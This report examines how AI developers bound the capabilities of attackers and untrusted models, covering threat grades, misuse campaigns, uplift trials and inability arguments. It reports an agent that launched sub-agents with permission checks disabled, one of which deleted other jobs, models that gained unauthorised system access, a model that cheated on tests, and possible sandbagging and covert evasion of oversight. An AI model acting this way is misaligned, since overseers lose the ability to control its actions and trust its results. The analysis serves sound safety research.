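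*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, reports Anthropic as saying that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop states that use new techniques. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security of about SL4 once models can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate research. For models that can automate research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the company's original commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also reports Anthropic's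 argument that a developer who slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones.

The two columns are an improvement on how NRC recorded its decisions because readers can see both the attackers Anthropic considers dangerous and the ones it undertakes to stop, though people can reasonably object to the weaker promise. In RAND's terms, the gap runs from ten people with $1 million to 100 people with $10 million. The columns would be more useful if Anthropic also said how often its defences should hold. The 2025 evaluation criticises the aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" for containing no number, and scores the policy at 10 per cent on that point.

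The other companies' reasons also concern what is practical or fair to ask of them. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards lose much of their value unless other developers adopt them too. For its most dangerous models, Meta promises to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". These reasons don't make a state less able to steal the weights. NRC could at least say that the armed forces were responsible for defending power plants against foreign states. Much of the equivalent protection for AI companies is still only proposed. *After Mythos*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, recommends that NSA extend its existing work with industry to help developers detect attacks by states.

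Developers planning for misuse also have to choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI and Meta both consider only "net new" harms, meaning those that the same people couldn't already cause at the same scale or cost. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Meta with a world without general-purpose AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because if developers compared each model only with the one before it, every release could look like a small step, even if the total change was large.

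### What attackers have done with AI

In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence group found that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to work faster, but not to do anything new. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own models that October. By then Anthropic had described a single criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. In November it reported on a suspected Chinese state campaign against about 30 targets, in which Claude carried out most of the operation.

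Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted the state campaign's methods. The table shows four cases, with some details from CyberScoop.

| Attackers | What they did |
|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
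| Affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | took access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Two Chinese undergraduates | produced more than a dozen potential attacks on unknown software flaws in a month |
| One hacktivist | targeted European political parties, using stolen access to AI models |

Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these against many victims would have needed many skilled operators. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* highlights breaches completed in two to three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims at once.

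RAND's grades can accommodate this, because they compare an operation with what a number of people could do and don't require that many people to take part. A hacktivist whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals is running an OC3 operation. But analysts can no longer assume that hobbyists stay in OC1. *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by the AI security company Irregular, anticipated this change. It listed running an attack from start to finish as the main ability AI help would add for someone technical but not expert.

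The cases are less useful for judging how attackers would fare against strong defences. The ShinyHunters affiliates searched widely for weakly protected systems and took what they found. Their long list of victims is evidence of speed and reach, but not of whether they could get into a specific well-guarded system chosen by someone else.

Counts of software flaws need similar care. By mid-November 2026 security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by Clubic (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but the number they exploit has roughly doubled along with the total, to about 1,400. The 1.4 per cent is an average, and attackers are far more likely to exploit a flaw in widely used software that guards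 something valuable.

### Attacks on AI companies

Few attacks on AI developers themselves are publicly recorded, and none of the three 2026 cases described here involved known theft of model weights.

In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors couldn't copy the model, but being able to use it may be enough for someone who wants help with an attack.

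In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for such research.

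Twelve hours is well within the several days that RAND allows an amateur, although Cathedral's researchers were professionals and the models they used may have been expensive to run. The intrusion is weak evidence about how hard it would be to steal weights, which Anthropic guards with separate measures, such as requiring two people to approve access. It is better evidence about how hard it would be to steal research ideas, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list internal communications as one of the places where those ideas are found and are hard to protect.

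The third case is only an accusation. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that model weights were accessed, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. An analyst should not count the case as an attack unless a court finds that it happened. But the allegation illustrates that an insider would need only a staff badge and a small device to spy on executives, with none of the money or hacking skill in RAND's definition of OC3.

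### Ordinary users and foreseeable misuse

Most users of an AI system aren't attackers, but many use it in ways its developer didn't intend. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

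This definition replaces the question of which misuse counts with the question of which behaviour counts, and it doesn't say how likely the behaviour has to be. The IEEE standard for automated driving at least requires a credible or measurable rate. AI providers are well placed to measure such a rate, since most of them log what people type.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people. Someone testing the system with a few hundred volunteers might never see such a conversation, but the provider should expect them. OpenAI also warned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure. When an event is this rare, false positives can distort the estimate, since a classifier that wrongly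 flags one ordinary user in a thousand adds about 800,000 people to the count.

Studies of chat logs show what people ask for better than why they ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) used AI classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by topic, without anyone reading them. About 4 per cent of messages concerned programming and about 2 per cent relationships and personal reflection. A classifier can identify a question about a lethal dose but often can't determine whether a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner asked it.

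Anthropic accidentally produced an unusual set of logs between May 2025 and April 2026, when the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for people whom outside firms had hired to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised testing, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

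This is only partly reassuring. If nobody in a random sample of 50,000 people attempts something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A service with 100 million users could then have 6,000 who would try. The contractors also weren't a random sample. They were paid to talk to the model and probably expected someone to read the results, whereas a person planning an attack would choose a more private account.

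### Attacks missing from the records

A company's records understate the share of its attackers who are skilled, because the stealthiest attackers go unnoticed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer catches half of all unskilled attackers and one in 20 skilled ones. If it catches 100 unskilled attackers and one skilled one, skilled attackers make up about 1 per cent of its records. But the true numbers are about 200 and 20, so skilled attackers make up about 9 per cent of the total.

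An accident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows how much can go unrecorded. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, the company might not have noticed.

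Monitoring may cover very little traffic. Anthropic's monitors examine 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic. If that category contained ten harmful exchanges and the monitors sampled at random, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of examining at least one. Some campaigns also cannot be detected from any single exchange. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. It therefore wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who now pay to have none kept.

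Companies publish only some of the attacks they detect. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. This selection makes attackers look more inventive than most of them are, while poor detection has the opposite effect. Analysts can't calculate how far the two biases offset each other, so they can use these reports to show that something is possible but not to estimate an exceedance rate.

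Past attackers also had weaker models. Apart from one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by training on its answers, all the misuse in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the safeguards on the stronger models, which may be part of the reason. But Fable went on general release only in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months of the period the report covered to try it, and few people had access to Mythos.

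The absence of attacks can be informative when many people have a motive to attack. Anthropic considered whether someone could plant hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads, take control of an agent exempt from the usual filters, and use it for work on biological weapons. It judged this extremely unlikely, partly because anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for free computing, and nobody is known to have hijacked them on a large scale. This is stronger evidence than a decade without attacks on nuclear plants, because many criminals want free computing and very few groups want to attack a reactor. But criminals can get free computing more easily by stealing access keys, and those who can do that have less reason to learn to hijack agents. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters, for example, used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run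 further attacks for about three weeks.

### How long a bound lasts

Developers can monitor and suspend people who use models hosted on the developers' own computers. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run in private, so attackers who use those models don't appear in any developer's threat report. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones therefore gives a rough idea of how long a developer can assume that ordinary attackers lack a given ability.

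In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. IAPS had earlier estimated that Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, were seven to eight months behind the US frontier.

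Meta commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year. If a company updated its assumptions about unskilled attackers only at an annual review, a lag of three to seven months could leave them out of date for five to nine months of the year. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag in cybersecurity applied to that model, open-weight models would have matched it in October or November. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August report thought some already had.

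These lags are averages over many tests, and an open-weight model can catch up sooner in the particular skill an attacker needs. The lags also hold only if nobody steals a closed model's weights. If a state stole and published them, amateurs would have the developer's own model with no lag. The limit a company assumes on thieves' capabilities therefore affects the limit it can assume for everyone else, so even a company that mainly fears lone criminals has good reason to worry about state attackers.

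Anthropic has made it harder to train a rival model on its models' answers and plans to keep more customer data to detect misuse. In the August report, it acknowledged that closing such routes to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Defences take much longer to build than these bounds stay valid. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to switch to its highest security level within six months of deciding to, and thinks they need to start on buildings and hardware now to be ready by 2028 or 2029. A company that waited for records of an OC5 operation against an AI developer would start years too late.

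## Experiments on what people can do with help from AI

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help than they could with other available help, such as a search engine. A developer can run a trial before it releases a model, so it doesn't have to wait for attackers to turn up in its records.

Most trials follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people with a stated level of skill, for example no more than two weeks of laboratory experience.
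2. They assign each person at random either to a group that may use AI or to a group with ordinary resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked.
3. Both groups attempt the same task, which stands in for part of a harmful project but is safe to carry out.
4. Judges who don't know which group a person belonged to score the results.

The main advantage of experiments over usage logs is random assignment. People who choose to use AI for a difficult project may already be more able or more determined than others, and analysts can't separate the effect of those traits from the model's help by reading the conversations.

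The early trials tested written plans. In 2024 OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the internet in a trial of 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with help from models from the summer of 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a useful bound on how much today's models could help.

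### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group had the internet without AI, while the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

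The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

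AI may have helped more with parts of the work. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI would raise success at a similar task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

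One explanation for the weak overall result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising, which a chatbot can't easily teach. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But there is also evidence that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The analysis covered a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method for one of the core tasks.

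In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 went on to finish the task, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had started the hands-on work with a combination that could succeed. The success rate at that stage was therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, where the old count implied 21 per cent. (Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the other people might have done worse even with good advice.)

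How long the result will last depends on whether poor manual skill or wrong answers from 2025 chatbots held participants back. Poor manual skill might remain a barrier for years, but the chatbots' errors may already have stopped being one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, also doubts that manual skill is much of a barrier, and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected.

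### What a null result can bound

If nobody in a trial succeeds, it is tempting to conclude that people like the participants can't do the task. Suppose that none of 60 novices succeeds. If each has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 fail is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which so complete a failure would happen only one time in 20:

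$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

A true success rate just under 5 per cent is therefore still plausible, and at that rate 1,000 similar attempts would produce about 49 successes. For a trial with $n$ people and no successes, the highest plausible success rate is roughly $3/n$. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 participants with access to AI, all of whom would have to fail.

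Four people with AI succeeded in the 2025 laboratory trial, so it was not a null result of this kind. The same method gives an upper limit of 11.5 per cent on the success rate with AI. The trial was null only in finding no significant difference between the groups, which concerns how much AI helped. The success rates themselves are a better starting point for an analyst who wants to know how many novices could finish such tasks.

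The trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but these estimates were too high, as were those of outside experts. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

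Larger trials are possible but slow. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its investigators, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while it was running. The investigator thinks skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since most of the costs are fixed, and proposes running such trials about twice a year.

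### Written plans and computer tasks

Trials on paper or on a computer are cheaper, and some have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so many participants were not using them as effectively as they could have.

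CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. When success is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of success rates. If 10 per cent of people succeed with the internet, 4.7 times the odds means 34 per cent succeed with AI, and if 50 per cent succeed with the internet, 82 per cent succeed with AI.

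The largest planning trial covers all four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write attack plans for fictional scenarios, with either the internet or an unreleased model. Some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and used the model to improve that plan the next day. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the score's range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

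By this rule, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test it no longer crossed the threshold. The rule is hard to meet because it requires statistical significance twice, after a correction that makes each test stricter. This protects the developer against false alarms, but a bound on what attackers can do needs more protection against missing real uplift. For chemical weapons, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but that wasn't enough to count as material uplift.

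A much smaller trial shows that a developer can learn little from an average when one person's score accounts for most of it. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the laboratory production of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and none had a search engine. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. The median was zero in both groups, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

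Reflection treats the participant who scored 56 as an outlier and concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The outlier is a fair reason to distrust the averages, but someone setting a capability bound should be most interested in that participant, because an attack needs only one capable attacker. With one such result in ten, the 95 per cent upper limit on how often novices would do this well with Kimi is 39 per cent. The trial also cannot show how much either model adds to ordinary resources, because no group worked without AI.

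### Volunteers, attackers and safe tasks

Some differences between the volunteers in these trials and real attackers make the results overstate what attackers can do, while others make the results understate it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, participants earned an hourly wage, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. A determined attacker can study at any time, recruit a friend who knows biology, and keep going after eight weeks. If each eight-week attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of success, someone who made six attempts in a year would have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure and some lack an ability they can't gain through practice.

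On the other hand, the volunteers were given a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, while an attacker might have to build one without attracting attention. Half of the volunteers also came from biological fields, though few had done much laboratory work, so "novice" here means someone more capable than a random member of the public.

How much AI helps people also depends on their skill in using it. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although pictures might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. METR's writer warns that trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, because it takes time for users to learn how to use it and for other companies to build tools around it. But heavier users in the laboratory trial didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone may not help.

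The safe tasks used in trials can be easier or harder than the real project. Hong and colleagues simplified some steps and let people attempt them separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them into one process, using the product of each step in the next. But they also set strict standards for success, and an attacker might get by with a cruder result or choose an easier route that the trial didn't include. Safety also limits the scoring in trials that ask people to write plans. The experts who wrote the scoring guide for Beam's trial left out several key points so that the guide couldn't help anybody, which meant that plans could score well or badly for the wrong reasons.

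Almost all of this evidence concerns novices, but a model that adds little for a beginner might remove the last obstacle for an expert team. METR's writer calls for trials with expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

### When the developer plays the attacker

The proposal for twice-yearly trials assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that its model could help people do serious harm. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs to assess that risk before release, and it has to consider people who will retrain the model as well as people who will chat with it.

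OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers played the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, which is a larger budget than RAND assigns to a crime syndicate in its grades. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

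The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. Finally, they compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

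| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, often by little |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | No comparison |

In simulated networks, neither the retrained model nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Extra training barely helped with hacking, because the model mostly failed from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and OpenAI released it.

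This method avoids the problem of unskilled volunteers, because the people drawing out the model's abilities were among the best in the world at it. But it measures only how well a model answers test questions, so it can't show how often people would succeed at a project with the model's help. The researchers also note that a real attacker might get further than they did, because their own training data were limited, they used simple tools, and they didn't restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

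OpenAI asked outside groups to review the work rather than repeat it, because the retraining took so many resources. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI considered only suggestions that its staff could carry out in 14 working days, and the review didn't cover attackers richer than the one OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which would give the retrained model to people who could never have paid for the retraining.

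METR's main criticism concerns the level at which OpenAI would have called the model dangerous. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level, so a retrained model no stronger than o3 also fell below it. But o3 was already ahead of human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't reveal or explain them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model is roughly as capable as o3 in biology, but can't check how close either model is to High.

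### What the help is compared with

All of these results depend on the choice of comparison, and a developer can make the same model look dangerous or harmless by choosing a different comparison. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of novices could complete a harmful task with a new model.

| Compared with | Success rate with that help | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 2% | 5 times the success rate |
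| AI models from two years earlier | 6% | 1.7 times |
| The best open-weight model available | 9% | 1.1 times |

All three figures can be correct at once. A comparison with the best open-weight model helps a developer decide whether to release a model, because it shows what an attacker would lose if the developer withheld it. The comparison is much less useful to a health agency planning for an outbreak, which has to prepare for the full 10 per cent regardless of whose model helped the attacker, and a capability bound should use that total too.

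The comparison also has to be fair. OpenAI retrained its own model but tested the rival open-weight models without retraining them or giving them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the rivals. As a result, OpenAI's release seemed to add more than it did, which is a safer error than making it seem to add less.

Comparing a new model with the best open-weight model also loses the protection of a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five successive models each raised success by a fifth, together they would raise it to about two and a half times its original level. Wallace and colleagues warned that such a series could raise capabilities to a dangerous level. By November 2026, gpt-oss-120b was itself among the 12 open-weight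 models that Reflection used to judge Beam.

Beam scored 61 per cent on a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, about twice the score needed to beat the median expert. It ranked first of the 13 models, but four others were within a point of it, and Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its label for models that make no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

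## Capability tests as bounds on untrusted AI models

Uplift trials measure what people can do with an AI model's help. Developers also need a bound on what a model could do by itself if it worked against them, because models now write code and carry out long tasks inside their companies with little supervision.

Analysts can assume the worst about a model's aims without assuming that it can achieve them. A hostile model still has to find a flaw in a defence before it can exploit one, and being hostile doesn't make it better at finding flaws. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker is determined but can't guess a 128-bit key.

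Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. In symbols,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

An analyst who treats a model as untrusted assumes it will try to cause harm. The risk is then at most the probability that an attempt would succeed, which depends on the model's abilities and the defences around it. Anthropic estimates both the probability of an attempt and the probability that it would succeed, and thinks its models are unlikely to have coherent hostile goals.

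Analysts assume the worst about a model's aims because aims are harder to test than abilities. A hostile model may behave well while somebody is watching, but a model can't easily appear more capable than it is. For example, it can deliberately fail a test that requires breaking into a network, but it can't pass without breaking in unless it cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of cheating in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a model doesn't cheat, its test score is a lower limit on its ability, but it is hard to know how far above the score its true ability lies.

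### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes it from two other arguments, that safeguards would stop even a capable model and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Developers can put any of these into a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. They cite a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. In general, the argument has five steps:

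1. Analysts name the harm precisely enough to test for it. Anthropic's April update lists six routes to harm, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research, or copying itself out of the company and running elsewhere.
2. They list the abilities that the harm requires.
3. They test each ability under strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out all that the model can do, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training.
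4. They add a safety margin, which is the distance deliberately left between the measured capability and the level at which safeguards would no longer suffice.
5. They test again when the model changes, or when somebody finds a better way of using it.

If a harm requires three abilities, analysts only have to show that the model lacks one of them. But that ability must be necessary, because otherwise the model might still be able to cause the harm without it.

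The tests are usually easier than the harmful project, so a model that fails them would presumably fail at the project too. Passing doesn't show whether a model could do the real thing. The argument therefore works best for weak models, and loses its evidence once models improve enough to pass the tests, possibly long before they become dangerous.

Models are much cheaper to test than people. A laboratory trial with 3,000 novices would be prohibitively expensive, while running a model 3,000 times may cost less than employing one person. If the model fails every time, its highest plausible success rate is about one in 1,000. However, that limit applies only to the prompt, tools and computing budget used in the test. If these are poor, 3,000 failures are little better than one as evidence of what the model could do with a better setup.

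Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) applies the fifth step by making its argument for Claude Opus 4 also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so they needed a new assessment. Deciding in advance when a safety argument stops applying is better than treating it as valid until someone objects.

### What recent risk reports claim

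By 2026 Anthropic could no longer argue that its best models lacked the technical skill to do serious damage. In April it described Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and acknowledged that the model had opportunities to take most of the actions the company was worried about. Anthropic argued instead that the model probably couldn't do such damage without anyone noticing.

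Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) leads with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. The relevant skills include reasoning without leaving a readable trace, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively when an opportunity comes. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models could hide sabotage. The company has seen no sabotage, which is good evidence that there is none if models can't hide it, but hardly any evidence if they can.

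Tests of concealment can fail because a model that is good at concealment could also conceal how good it is, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic's best answer is that models improve gradually, so a model that hides its abilities perfectly would have had predecessors that hid them badly, and Anthropic would have caught some of those. This argument is persuasive when each model is only a little better than the last. But Anthropic says the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier ones, so it now gives this kind of argument less weight.

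A bound on a model's ability to act covertly also doesn't show whether its developer would notice actions the model makes no effort to hide. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, because an outside firm had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were trying to conceal anything.

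METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

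The review was relatively light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing. Their reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, matters more than the agreement because it justifies less confidence with every new model, whereas safeguards that work may continue to work.

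The tests of that capability are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model it used internally, than in its earlier assessments. So the case for low risk rested mostly on capability limits that Anthropic was becoming less able to measure.

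The same difficulty had appeared in February, when Anthropic argued that its models weren't close to automating research. The models already passed most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. By November METR had much fuller access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

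OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. While still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that level, and it strengthened its safeguards and security controls as a result. This was the right decision, because a developer should rely on a model's inability to do something only when there is clear evidence of that inability.

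### Why tests can read too low

A capability test can underestimate a model because the testers used it badly, because they stopped too soon, or because the model held back.

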